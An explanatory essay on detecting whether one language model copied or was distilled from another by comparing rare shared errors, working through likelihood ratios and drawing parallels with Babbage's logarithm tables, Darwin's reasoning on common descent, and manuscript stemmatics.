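# Shared Errors and Shared Correct Answers as Evidence That One Language Model Copied Another

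## What does it mean to say that one language model copied another?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers often build a new model out of an older one, or train it on text that an older one wrote, and they do not always disclose this. An outsider who suspects copying seldom has the developer's records and usually has to put the same questions to both models and compare their answers. Most agreement is weak evidence of copying, because two well-made models will both answer most questions correctly. Shared mistakes look more revealing. Editors of manuscripts, examiners and mapmakers used them to detect copying long before language models existed, as did Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines.

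### Babbage's six misprints

In the 1820s, navigators and surveyors used printed tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, for long calculations. Babbage compared the existing tables while preparing one for the survey of Ireland. In *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*, Babbage (1827) reported six wrong entries that recurred in one table after another. All six go back to the table that Adriaan Vlacq published in Gouda in 1628.

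The logarithm of 57,628 to ten decimal places is 4.7606335475 whoever computes it, so two people working independently would produce thousands of matching correct entries. Vlacq's table has 4.7606335875, with an 8 where a 4 belongs, and the very next entry has a 4 where an 8 belongs. Lardner (1834), in *The Calculating Engine*, an article in the Edinburgh Review, attributed the two errors to a printing accident in which two loose pieces of type stuck to the inking-balls and the pressmen put each back in the other's place. Someone who computed the two entries afresh would have no reason to repeat these errors, because the accident had nothing to do with logarithms.

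The Royal Society's library in London held a logarithm table in Chinese characters that acknowledged no source. Babbage looked up six entries that were wrong in Vlacq's table and found the same six errors. He called the conclusion that its makers had copied Vlacq "irresistible". *Vlacq's tables in Chinese* (Roegel, 2012) reprints Babbage's passage and sets the six printed values beside the correct ones. Each printed value has a single wrong digit, the same one as in Vlacq.

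Babbage was right, and other evidence supports his conclusion. Roegel cites a handwritten note of 1721 by Ignatius Kögler, a Jesuit in Beijing, in a surviving copy of the table, and a letter of 1742 in which another Jesuit, Antoine Gaubil, wrote that Europeans there had directed the making of Chinese logarithms. But this was hardly a blind test of the method, since Babbage may have known the answer before he looked, as Roegel points out. The Austrian table-maker Georg Vega had announced in the preface to his 1794 tables that Vlacq's work had been reissued in Beijing, and Babbage used Vega's tables to check his proofs.

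Lardner's article extended the count. All six errors appeared in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 and in six sets from elsewhere in Europe. Only Vega's tables and the later printings of a French table by Callet were free of them. The article is weaker confirmation of Babbage's account than an independent count would be, because Babbage supplied most of its technical material, according to *Automatic Computation*, a study of his methods.

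A table without the known errors may still be a copy. Vega's table derives from Vlacq's but lacks the six errors because Vega corrected them. Campbell-Kelly (1987), in *Charles Babbage's Table of Logarithms (1827)*, found that Babbage had computed no new logarithms. He had Callet's table reset and corrected it against others, but he did not catch every error. In a letter of May 1872 (*Mr. Sang's Seven Figure Logarithms*), Sang traced a wrong last digit in the logarithm of 52,943 to another misprint in Vlacq. The error had passed into the tables of Taylor, Callet and Hutton, and into an 1841 printing of Babbage's.

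### Weights, outputs and two forms of copying

A language model's output, the text it produces, corresponds to the printed page. To produce that text, a program uses numbers called weights or parameters, billions of them in a large model. The program converts the text so far into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

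A model's weights begin as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The training program takes a passage of real text, has the model predict each next token, and scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. If the passage is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.25 scores about 1.39, and one that gave it 0.9 scores about 0.11. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, many facts and a fair number of the mistakes in the text. Developers usually then train the model on sample answers or reward it for responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

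Two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights even if they train on the same text, so closely matching weights are hard to explain without copying. But many companies keep their weights private and sell access through a website or programming interface, so outsiders see only the outputs. The same model can also answer a question differently each time, because the program picks tokens partly by chance. A careful comparison therefore requires asking each question many times or making the program always pick the most likely token.

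"Copying" can mean two things here. The first is weight derivation, in which a developer starts from another model's weights and changes them. The developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on new examples, merge its weights with those of other models, or compress it by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. All of these methods require the original model's weights, which the developer may have downloaded, licensed or stolen.

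In output training, which engineers usually call distillation, the developer needs only the answers of an existing model, the teacher. They send it questions and train another model, the student, to be more likely to produce the teacher's answers. The student has its own weights and can differ from the teacher in size and design. Some operators also reveal the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible tokens, and the student can learn from those too.

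Printing offers a rough parallel. Babbage's publisher printed from stereotype plates, which were whole pages cast in metal. A printer who got hold of such plates could alter a few figures and issue the result as a new table, which is close to weight derivation. The makers of the Chinese table needed only a printed copy of Vlacq to work from, which is closer to output training. The parallel fails at one important point, because a person copying a table copies every entry, while a student model is trained on the teacher's answers to some questions and must then answer others that nobody put to the teacher. Only experiments can settle whether it will make the teacher's mistakes on those.

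The two forms can also occur together. A developer may fine-tune one company's downloaded weights on answers from another company's model, producing a model derived from both. Developers can also train on another model's outputs unintentionally, because the web now contains a good deal of text written by language models, and a developer who trains on web pages collected in bulk will include some of it unknowingly.

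"Copying" is not in itself an accusation, since many licences allow it. For mathematical tables, Campbell-Kelly likewise distinguishes between plagiarism, which is taking someone else's work wholesale, and compiling a new table from existing ones. Babbage accused the makers of the Chinese table of copying, although his own table was a compilation. Shared errors can show where figures came from, but not whether anyone was entitled to use them.

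### Four explanations for similar answers

Suppose two models, A and B, give very similar answers. B may derive from A's weights or have been trained on A's outputs. The similarity may also have arisen without any copying between them.

Two works can share errors without either having copied the other if both drew on a common source. Two of the thirteen London tables could share all six errors because both took them from Vlacq, even if neither compiler had seen the other's table. Two models can likewise share errors because both drew on the same encyclopedia page with a wrong date, the same collection of practice questions with a faulty answer key, or the outputs of the same third model. In the last case, both models copied the third, but neither copied the other. A shared error can also suggest the wrong direct source. Henry Briggs's 1624 table had a misprint in the logarithm of 80. Vlacq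 repeated it when he extended Briggs's table, and it passed from Vlacq's table to the Chinese one. Roegel warns that someone comparing only Briggs's table with the Chinese one might conclude that the Chinese table was copied directly from Briggs's.

The remaining explanation is independent convergence, where two models arrive at the same answer separately. This is normal for right answers, but it also happens with wrong ones more often than one might expect. Lardner reported that three or more people working separately for Gaspard de Prony, who directed the great French tables of the 1790s, computed the same wrong value. The astronomer Francis Baily found another case in a star catalogue. Two people had separately computed the position of the star χ Cephei and got the same wrong figures, identical in every digit. A third person checked the catalogue and missed the error. Baily suspected a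 mistake and recomputed the position, but got the same wrong result on his first attempt.

So shared errors can occur without copying, and some are more likely than others to be made independently. Something in the χ Cephei calculation evidently led competent people to the same slip, but nothing in the logarithm of 57,628 would lead anyone to put an 8 in that particular place. When the question itself makes a mistake likely, people or models that have never had any contact will make the same one.

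### Four kinds of answer

The same distinction sorts the answers that language models give.

| Kind of answer | Example | What unrelated models would do |
|---|---|---|
| Common right answer | Asked for the capital of Australia, both models answer Canberra | Nearly all give it |
| Common wrong answer | Both answer Sydney | Many of those that err give it |
| Rare wrong answer, or idiosyncratic error | Both answer Ballarat | Hardly any give it |
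| Arbitrary choice | Asked to invent a name for a lighthouse, both answer Corran Bell | It depends on how popular the choice is |

Sydney and Ballarat are equally wrong as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", but a shared answer of Ballarat is much stronger evidence of copying, because anyone might answer Sydney. The two errors differ in their background rate, the probability that an unrelated model of similar ability would give the same answer to the same question. There is no sharp line between common and rare errors. The background rate needs to be measured, because an error that looks bizarre to a human reader may be widespread among models.

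An arbitrary choice can be as good evidence of copying as a mistake. Besides errors, Roegel's case for Vlacq as the source of the Chinese table of numbers rests on the table having Vlacq's ten decimal places, his range from 1 to 100,000 and his page layout of three columns with fifty values in each. A table-maker could have chosen differently on any of these without being wrong. But arbitrary choices can also be popular. People asked to name a number between one and ten say seven much more than a tenth of the time, so if two people both say seven, that is almost no evidence that they conferred.

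A shared answer is evidence of copying to the extent that an unrelated model would rarely have given it, whether the answer is right, wrong or neither. This is more exact than the claim, often made, that shared errors prove copying. Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if copying took place divided by its probability if it did not. A rare match is evidence against independent convergence, but the two models may still have a common source. The match alone also does not show which model came first or whether weights or outputs passed between them.

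These distinctions affect both money and reputations. Some developers publish their weights under licences that require later users to name the original or that restrict commercial use, and a company that relabels a derived model as its own breaks those terms. Many companies that sell access to their models forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, and showing that a customer broke this separate promise takes separate evidence. Companies have publicly accused rivals of distillation, and a wrongly accused developer has as much interest in a reliable test as its accuser.

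Ancestry also matters for safety. If researchers find a harmful bias or a hidden weakness in one model, they will want to know which other models descend from it and may have the same fault. Shared ancestry also makes it riskier to use one model to check another, because both may make the same errors. Lardner described how table-makers looked for errors by comparing tables from different authors, assuming that figures which agreed must be correct. Comparing twenty tables that all derived from Vlacq would not have revealed the six wrong numbers they shared.

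## Why is a rare shared mistake stronger evidence than a shared right answer?

If two models both name Ballarat as the capital of Australia, that is stronger evidence of copying than if both name Canberra. A short calculation shows how much stronger, and which conditions must hold for the result to be reliable.

### What a match is worth

Suppose an investigator puts the same questions to a source model and a suspect. If the suspect is unrelated to the source, it gives the source's answer to a given question with probability q, the background rate. If it is a copy, assume it repeats the source's answer with probability c and otherwise answers as an unrelated model would. The value of c depends on how much of the source's behaviour the copy retained. It is 1 for an exact duplicate and close to 0 for a model whose developer used only a little of the source's text.

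A copy can match the source in two ways. It may repeat the source's answer, which has probability c, or it may answer independently and happen to agree, which has probability (1 − c) × q. The total is c + (1 − c)q. An unrelated model matches with probability q, so the likelihood ratio is

(c + (1 − c)q) / q = (1 − c) + c/q.

A copy gives a different answer only when it answers independently and disagrees, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − q). An unrelated model disagrees with probability 1 − q. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1 − c for a mismatch, whatever the background rate q.

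With c = 0.3, meaning that a copy would repeat three answers in ten, the formula gives these values for four different questions:

| What the investigator sees | Background rate q | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Both give a common right answer | 0.95 | 1.016 |
| Both make a popular mistake | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Both make a rare mistake | 0.02 | 15.7 |
| The two answers differ | any | 0.7 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 would not change the investigator's estimate of whether the suspect is a copy. The ratio is barely above 1 for the common right answer and a little higher for the popular mistake, but the rare mistake is nearly sixteen times as probable if the suspect is a copy than if it is not.

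The investigator combines several questions by multiplying their ratios. Two rare mistakes give 15.7 × 15.7, or about 246. About 176 common right answers, with no mismatch among them, give the same 15.7 as one rare mistake. This is why two models' agreement on thousands of easy questions can give little reason to suspect copying.

### Counting the mismatches

Each mismatch lowers the odds of copying only slightly, multiplying them by 0.7, but there are usually many mismatches. An accuser who lists only the striking matches leaves all of them out.

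Suppose the source makes twenty mistakes, each with a background rate of 0.02, and the investigator checks the suspect on all twenty. The conclusion depends heavily on whether the mismatches go into the calculation:

| Matches out of 20 | Ratio from the matches alone | Ratio with the mismatches included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 246 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3,870 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 15 million | 100,000 |

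If a model shares only one of the twenty mistakes, the accuser's figure, which counts only the match, is 15.7 to 1 in favour of copying. The full figure, which also counts the nineteen mismatches, is about 56 to 1 against it. The full figure is more sensible because about a third of unrelated models would share at least one of the mistakes by chance, while a copy that repeated three answers in ten would share about six on average. Six matches are overwhelming evidence of copying, even after counting the fourteen mismatches.

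Babbage avoided this problem because he already had his list of six wrong entries when he opened the Chinese table. All six matched, so he had no mismatches to leave out.

The factor of 0.7 comes from assuming that c is 0.3, and in practice nobody knows c beforehand. One match in twenty is strong evidence against copying at that rate, but with c = 0.05 the ratio is about 1.3, which is close to neutral. A single genuine mismatch rules out an exact duplicate, for which c is 1 and 1 − c is zero. The value of c matters less when there are many matches. For six matches in twenty, the combined ratio is about 10,000 with c = 0.1, 100,000 with c = 0.3 and 17,000 with c = 0.5, so an investigator would reach the same verdict with any of the three.

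### Rare right answers

The formula does not account for whether an answer is correct. If only 2% of comparable models would answer a question correctly, a shared right answer has a ratio of 15.7, the same as an equally rare shared mistake.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) derives the same formula for websites that copy data from each other. It assumes that each question has one true answer and n equally likely false ones, and that a source working alone is wrong with probability ε. Such a source gives the true answer with probability 1 − ε and any particular false answer with probability ε/n. Substituting these for q gives the factors in the paper's equation.

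Mistakes are a good place to look for rare answers because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over fifty wrong answers, its background rate is 0.8 for the right answer and 0.004 for each wrong one. With c = 0.3, a shared right answer has a ratio of about 1.08 and a shared wrong answer has a ratio of about 76.

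But right answers can be rare too. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which ten sources list the capitals of five American states, with a copying rate of 0.8 and fifty possible wrong capitals for each state. When two sources that are right 99% of the time both correctly give Phoenix as the capital of Arizona, the ratio is about 1.01. When two sources that are right only 20% of the time both give Phoenix, the ratio is about 5, because they are unlikely to both be right independently.

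When the two poor sources both name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, the ratio is about 49. They share three wrong answers and one right one and differ on the fifth state, which leaves a probability of 0.00004 that neither copied the other. The two accurate sources also share four answers, all right, but for them this probability falls only from 0.8 to 0.79.

This example is weak because it assumes that fifty wrong answers are equally likely. The poor sources also agree that the capital of New York is New York City and that the capital of Florida is Miami, and each of these matches earns a ratio of more than 45. But these are common mistakes, like saying Sydney for Australia. Someone who gets the capital of New York State wrong will very likely say New York City. If 60% of such poor sources would say it, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Li and colleagues note that the assumption can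 be relaxed, and Dong and colleagues offer a version for uneven errors. However, that version uses the average chance that two wrong sources agree, so it would still give a shared Sydney and a shared Ballarat the same weight. A background rate for each answer is better where an investigator can get one.

The argument also covers choices that are neither right nor wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2010), in *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, compared online bookshops and counted unusual formatting as evidence alongside unusual values. A shop may write an author as "Loshin, Peter" or "Peter Loshin", with or without initials. If two shops share an uncommon format, that is some reason to suspect copying, even if every name is correct. They also counted it as evidence when two shops listed a book that few others stocked.

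This symmetry between right and wrong answers can fail for two reasons. First, a model may give a rare right answer because it is more capable, so the background rate has to come from models about as capable as the suspect. A question that almost every small model gets wrong may be easy for all the large ones. Second, a copier may correct the mistakes it notices, as Vega did with the six errors in Vlacq's logarithms. Conspicuous errors would then have a lower c than the rest of the material. If a copy repeats only one conspicuous error in ten, a match on such an error at q = 0.02 is worth 5.9 instead of 15.7.

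### When the background rate is wrong

So far we have treated q as known. In practice we have to estimate it, and when q is small, the result is very sensitive to the estimate.

Suppose the investigator believes that a mistake has a background rate of 0.02, but the true rate is 0.3, perhaps because the wording of the question leads many models to make it. The correct ratio for a match is then 0.7 + 0.3/0.3 = 1.7, but the investigator would calculate 15.7.

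An error in the background rate matters more as matches accumulate. For the suspect model that shared six mistakes out of twenty, the ratio was about 100,000 in favour of copying. If the true rate is 0.3 for all twenty, the ratio becomes 0.16, or about 6 to 1 against copying, because an unrelated model would be expected to share six of the twenty and a copy about ten. With the same matches and mismatches, changing the estimated background rate turns very strong evidence for copying into moderate evidence against it.

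An investigator can estimate how often a mistake occurs without copying by putting the questions to control models, meaning models known to be unrelated to the source. But a small number of controls cannot establish that a mistake is very rare. If none of twenty control models makes it, the true background rate could still be as high as 0.14 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.9. Treating the rate as zero would make the ratio infinite, so a cautious investigator uses the higher figure or tests more controls.

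The choice of control models matters as much as their number. Investigators need to measure the background rate of a mistake among models that resemble the suspect in everything except the alleged copying, including size, language and the kind of text in their training data. Otherwise they may mistake the effects of similar training for copying, just as an examiner may mistake errors that students learned from the same textbook for cheating.

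The opposite danger is that some of the controls are themselves copies. If several descend from the source without our knowledge, they will repeat its rare mistakes and make them look common. The 2010 study by Dong and colleagues deals with the equivalent problem among bookshops, where a book may seem widely stocked only because many shops copied one listing. Their method gives less weight to sources that probably copied. Its estimates of who copied and how common something is depend on each other, so the program repeats the two calculations until the answers settle.

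In a small example from the 2009 paper, five sources give the employers of five researchers, and the program is not told which answers are true. It first calculated a 0.87 probability of a link between two of the sources because they agreed on three researchers. The probability fell to 0.18 once the program had accepted those three answers as true, because independent sources are likely to share true answers.

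### Linked errors and missing explanations

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the matches are independent. Two of the errors in Vlacq's table came from a single printing accident. A second printer who had the same accident would have made both errors, so counting them as two independent coincidences would exaggerate the case for copying.

One error by a language model can lead to others, which are easily miscounted as independent evidence. A model that attributes a novel to the wrong author may also get the author's birthplace, nationality and other works wrong. Multiplying the ratios for three such matches gives 15.7 × 15.7 × 15.7, or about 3,870, but if one misattribution produced all three, the combined ratio should be little more than 15.7. It is safest to choose questions on unrelated subjects or to count connected errors as a single match.

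Copying one item can also be linked to copying another. In the bookshop study, a shop that copied a book's title also tended to copy its list of authors. A student model trained on a teacher's chemistry answers might share many of the teacher's chemistry mistakes but none of its history mistakes. A single value of c for every question would describe this student badly, so an investigator would do better to analyse the subjects separately.

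The formula also compares copying only with independence and leaves out the possibility of a common source, a limit that setting q more carefully cannot remove. Dong and colleagues point out that their equation can give a high probability of dependence to two sources that both copied a third, or to two at either end of a chain of copies. The 2010 method is designed to separate direct copying from these cases by examining all the sources together. It can still misclassify two copies of a hidden source as direct copies of each other, because it cannot account for a source missing from its data.

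The basic formula also doesn't show who copied whom. Dong and colleagues suggest a partial clue. If the answers two sources share are much less accurate than the rest of one source's answers, that source is more likely to be the copier, since it seems to have taken its poor answers from elsewhere. This test needs enough unshared answers to judge each source on its own, and it fails if the two are about equally accurate.

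### Prior odds and large searches

A likelihood ratio of 15.7 does not mean that copying is 15.7 times as probable as independence. It means that the investigator should multiply whatever odds they had before by 15.7:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

If one pair of models in a hundred is related, the odds that a given pair is related are 1 to 99 before any comparison. One rare shared mistake raises them to 15.7 to 99, a probability of about 14%. A second rare shared mistake, with no mismatches, raises the probability to about 71%. If the investigator already thought copying was as likely as not, perhaps because a former employee had reported it, one rare shared mistake would raise the probability to 94%.

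The starting odds should reflect everything known apart from the answers, including whether the suspect's developer could obtain the source's weights or bought access to its outputs, and which model came first. Often little of this is known. The review *Evidence and Evolution* (2010) quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's warning that if the prior probabilities are obscure, "the same will be true of the posterior probabilities". The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the starting odds, which is a good reason to report it separately and let readers supply their own odds.

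Prior odds matter most when an investigator has no particular suspect and searches many models for a suspicious pair. Suppose the investigator compares every pair among a hundred models, 4,950 in all, on twenty rare mistakes with a background rate of 0.02. The chance that an unrelated pair shares three or more is about 0.7%, so if all the pairs were unrelated, about 35 would still do so. Three matches are therefore unremarkable in a search of this size, though they might deserve attention if the investigator had named the pair in advance.

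The chance that even one unrelated pair in the whole search would have six or more matches is about 1%.

One way to correct for a search is to require stronger evidence as the number of pairs grows. If the investigator will accept a 5% chance of any false accusation in 4,950 comparisons, the false positive rate for each pair has to be about one in 100,000. Another way is to set prior odds based on how many pairs are likely to be related. If perhaps ten of the 4,950 are, the starting odds for any pair are 1 to 494. A likelihood ratio of 9, from three matches, raises the probability only to about 2%, while a ratio of 100,000, from six, raises it to over 99%. With either correction, the investigator in this example should ignore pairs with three matches and closely examine any pair with six.

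The state capitals example uses a prior of 0.1 for copying in each direction, which means assuming that one pair in five is related before looking at any data. That may be reasonable for a few websites that someone already suspects, but for a hundred models it would mean expecting 990 of the 4,950 pairs to be related.

Real searches can be much larger. The bookshop study covered 877 shops, which make 384,126 possible pairs, and estimated that copying was more likely than not in 465 of those pairs. In a search of that size, a test that wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in a thousand would produce about 384 false alarms. A list of a few hundred suspects therefore means little unless the false positive rate is much lower than that. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, not an estimate of the study's own errors.

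An investigator can also search too widely within one pair of models by trying thousands of questions and reporting only the five strangest agreements. Fixing the questions in advance and reporting every answer prevents this.

### The same argument in biology

Darwin faced the same problem in deciding which resemblances between species came from a shared ancestor. In *On the Origin of Species* (Darwin, 1859), he called adaptive traits "almost valueless" for tracing descent, even though they matter most to the animal. Whales and fishes both have streamlined bodies and fin-like limbs because both swim. Unrelated animals living in water could be expected to evolve these traits independently, much as two competent models learn the same right answers.

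Darwin put more trust in features that seemed trivial, such as the angle of a jaw or the way an insect folds its wing, provided they occurred across many species with very different habits. The difference in habits serves as a control, since it makes it unlikely that a common way of life produced the feature. He accepted that any single feature might mislead, but thought that several trivial ones occurring together made common descent almost certain.

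Darwin remarked that the fin-like limbs that mislead a naturalist who compares whales with fishes are a sign of true kinship among whales. He reasoned that whales agree in so many other characters that they must be related, and so must have inherited their limbs too. The same reasoning applies to copied tables. The six errors showed that the Chinese table came from Vlacq, so it was reasonable to think that the thousands of correct entries did too, although they had proved almost nothing by themselves.

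In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, Sober and Steel (2015) used likelihood ratios to examine Darwin's claims. If two species separated from their common ancestor very recently, a trait they share favours common over separate ancestry by a factor of about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. This factor is about 50 when p = 0.02 and about 1.05 when p = 0.95.

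For older ancestors they used a model in which each line of descent occasionally loses its current trait and draws a replacement at random, at a rate r. If the two species separated t years ago, the ratio is

1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt).

The last term, e^(−2rt), is the probability that neither line has made such a replacement since they separated. If we call it c and rearrange, the ratio becomes (1 − c) + c/p, which is the formula for a match between a source and a suspect, with p as the background rate. In the biological version, c falls with time. For a trait with p = 0.02, the ratio is 50 just after the separation, drops to 15.7 when c reaches 0.3, and approaches 1 as more time passes.

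On the likelihood account, how strongly a similarity supports common ancestry depends on which similarity it is. This is a fair reply to *Modus Darwin and the real modus darvinii* (2011), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, which argues that if bare similarity were enough to show ancestry, all dice would have a common ancestor. A shared cubic shape means little, because anyone who wants to roll a number from one to six has good reason to make a cube. But making opposite faces add up to seven is a convention, so two dice-makers who both follow it more probably inherited it from the same tradition.

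Sober and Steel found that Darwin was right about some adaptive traits and wrong about others. When selection favours a new trait, such as fins in swimming animals, unrelated species tend to acquire it, so sharing it is weaker evidence of common ancestry than sharing a neutral trait. A shared trait that selection works against is stronger evidence than either. This fits the simple rule about rarity.

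The rule fails for what biologists call stabilising selection, which preserves a trait that a species already has. Darwin noted that a human hand, a bat's wing, a porpoise's fin and a horse's leg contain the same framework of bones. The bones are useful to all four animals, yet they look like good evidence of common descent. Sober and Steel explain that selection can keep an inherited trait in place for longer without making it more common among unrelated species. In the formula, p stays the same and c is higher. If there are a hundred equally likely traits and selection halves the rate of replacement, the ratio can be up to 5.5 times the ratio for a neutral trait of the same rarity.

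Equally rare features can differ in how strongly they support copying. Sharing a feature that copies tend to keep is stronger evidence of copying than sharing one they tend to lose. If the suspected copy lacks a feature that copies tend to keep, that is also stronger evidence against copying.

Multiplying the ratios for pairs of species can overstate the evidence when several species share a trait. Suppose three species descend separately from one ancestor and share a trait with p = 0.02, and each pair has a ratio of 15.7. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 3,870, but Sober and Steel's formula for all three species at once gives about 432, because the third comparison largely repeats the evidence from the other two. The same caution would apply to an investigator who found one rare mistake in three models and counted each pair as a separate coincidence.

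They also give a case in which a shared trait is evidence against common ancestry. There are three possible traits, and an ancestor has X1 or X3 with probability 0.49 each and X2 with probability 0.02. In the line leading to species A, selection turns X1 into X2 but leaves X3 alone. In the line leading to species B, it turns X3 into X2 but leaves X1 alone. Both species have X2.

If species A and B had a common ancestor with X1, only A would have changed to X2. If the ancestor had X3, only B would have. Both can therefore have X2 only if the ancestor already had it, which has a probability of about 0.02. If the species had separate ancestors, A would end up with X2 if its ancestor had X1 or X2, and B would if its ancestor had X3 or X2. Each of these has a probability of about 0.51, so the probability that both species have X2 is about 0.26. The shared trait therefore favours separate ancestry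 by about 13 to 1.

The example is contrived, and Sober and Steel say that the conditions that rule it out hold very widely. It violates the condition that any state of the ancestor that makes the trait more likely in one descendant must also make it more likely in the other. The copying formula relies on a similar assumption, that a suspect model either repeats the source's answer or answers independently of the source. A developer who trained a model to avoid the source's answers would break that assumption. The model would match the source less often than an unrelated model does, and under the formula every mismatch would count as evidence that it was independent.

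## How do editors of manuscripts use shared errors, and how well does it work?

Most ancient and medieval works survive only in copies of copies, and the copies differ. An editor who can work out which copies descend from which has a better chance of recovering the lost original. Editors call a family tree of manuscripts a stemma, and they call the study of these trees stemmatics. Carl Johan Schlyter, a Swedish legal historian, produced the first modern stemma in 1827. Roelli (2020), in *Handbook of Stemmatology*, considers shared errors the strongest tool for building one.

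### Grouping manuscripts by their errors

The method is usually named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German scholar. Lachmann never wrote a guide to it, according to the University of Zurich, but the German classicist Paul Maas later did in his *Textkritik*.

Editors who use shared errors to work out how manuscripts are related assume that all surviving copies of a work go back to one original. Every copy that has the original wording of a passage inherited it through a chain of scribes, so sharing that wording doesn't show which copies are most closely related, as the University of Helsinki's *Common errors method* explains. A shared mistake is more useful because a scribe introduced it in one copy, and normally only that copy and its descendants have it.

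Suppose that four manuscripts contain the sentence "Oswin sold eleven grey mares at Thirsk to pay for the bell", with these differences:

| Place in the sentence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Oswin sold | mares | nuns | nuns | mares |
| Where he sold them | at Thirsk | at Thirsk | (missing) | at Thirsk |
| What he paid for | bell | well | bell | bell |

B and C both have "nuns", which is plainly wrong. Two scribes are very unlikely to have made this mistake independently, since nothing in the sentence suggests nuns. Maas called an error like this conjunctive, meaning that it joins the manuscripts that share it. It shows that B derives from C, C derives from B, or both derive from a lost manuscript with the same error.

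To decide between these, an editor looks for what Maas called separative errors. By his definition, reproduced in the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)*, an error in one manuscript proves that a second does not derive from the first if the second has the right reading and no scribe in between could have restored it by guessing.

C leaves out "at Thirsk". The sentence reads well without those words, so a scribe working from C could not have known they were missing. B has them, so B does not derive from C. B has "well" instead of "bell", which also makes sense, so a scribe working from B would have had no reason to change it. C has "bell", so C does not derive from B. The remaining possibility is that both go back to a lost manuscript that had "nuns", "at Thirsk" and "bell".

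A and D agree in all three places, but this does not make them a pair, because each may have descended separately from the original and kept its wording.

The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas. Where the sense requires *omnia* ("all things"), one manuscript has it and two others have *divina* ("divine things"). If each of the two also has separative errors against the other, an editor can trace them to a lost common ancestor. But Aquinas was commenting on a treatise about the names of God, so two scribes might independently write "divine" there by mistake. An editor would want more evidence than this one error before drawing the tree.

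Maas worked out his two definitions surprisingly late. Their earliest version is in a one-page text from October 1935, which he expanded into an essay two years later. Ziffer (2021) published the one-page text in *Stemmatologisches*.

### Direction and lost copies

In the example, B differs from A in two places and from C in two places, so counting differences doesn't show which one B is closer to. The pattern of differences is more informative. Only "mares" and "nuns" divide the four manuscripts two against two, with A and D on one side and B and C on the other.

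The pattern doesn't show which side has the error. If the original had "nuns", then A and D would share a mistake, and B and C would share only the original wording. The editor decides that "nuns" is the error by using knowledge from outside the manuscripts, that people sell mares and do not sell nuns.

Merivuori and Roos make the same point in *Some Observations on the Applicability of Normalized Compression Distance to Stemmatology* with four versions of a rumour: "Tweety is a nerd", "Tweety is a bird", "Sweety is a bird" and "Sweety has a bird". The versions are easy to arrange in a chain with one change at each step, but the texts alone do not show where in the chain the rumour started.

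Editors call this decision about direction "polarising the tree". To make it, they usually need to know something about the author's habits and period, but Roelli admits that an editor often knows very little about these at first. So the work is partly circular, because an editor's view of which readings are errors determines the tree, and the tree then influences that view. Roelli compares the process to a spiral, because each pass improves the editor's understanding, and adds that further evidence can refute a wrong tree. That is fair, but an early misjudgement could still survive several passes. Babbage did not have this problem, since anyone could recompute a logarithm to find out which entry was wrong.

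Shared errors are also poor evidence about lost copies in the middle of a chain, because an intermediate copy with no new errors can't be detected from the wording. Suppose C had both "nuns" and "well" in addition to its missing words. C would then have all of B's errors and one of its own, which is what we would expect if a scribe had copied C from B. But the scribe might equally have copied a lost manuscript that was an accurate copy of B.

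### Coincidences, corrections and mixed sources

The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* quotes the Italian scholar Paolo Trovato's rule that editors should use only important errors that arose once. This is good advice, but the entry acknowledges that such errors are hard to identify in practice. The copying history is nearly always unknown, so an editor can't check whether two scribes made the same mistake independently.

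Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018), in *Copystree*, avoided this problem by inventing a game that records who copied what. Players had up to three minutes to retype a passage of 55 to 111 words, which the game displayed as an image so that they couldn't cut and paste. To imitate ageing manuscripts, the program covered parts of the text with coloured dots or deleted letters. It then gave the damaged copies to other players.

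One text was a passage from Christopher Marlowe's *Hero and Leander*, which players copied ten times. In several cases, the same new word appeared in two separate lines of descent. Players had to guess at words with missing letters, and often only a few words fit a gap, so these errors had a high background rate. Some of the coincidences may not have been fully independent, because one person could copy several versions of the same text and might have remembered an earlier guess.

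Players in the game also corrected each other's mistakes, tending to restore correct spelling and good sense. One typing error disappeared in the next copy, evidently because the second player saw what the word should be. Differences from the original built up more slowly than they would have if each round of copying had added its errors independently. In the example Pompei and colleagues give of a mistake that produced a different but meaningful sentence, the next player kept the mistake.

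Editors can easily recognise "nuns" as an error, but so can a scribe, who may replace it. Because "well" makes sense, it is likely to last longer, but an editor who had only B would never suspect it. Maas's definition deals with half of this problem by requiring that no scribe could have corrected a separative error. The editor still has to judge what a scribe centuries ago could have guessed.

Contamination, the editors' term for a scribe's use of more than one manuscript, is harder to deal with. Howe, a Cambridge biologist who has built family trees of Chaucer manuscripts, distinguishes two forms. A scribe may switch sources partway through, or consult several at once and pick readings from among them. Howe compares contamination to genes passing between species instead of from parent to offspring.

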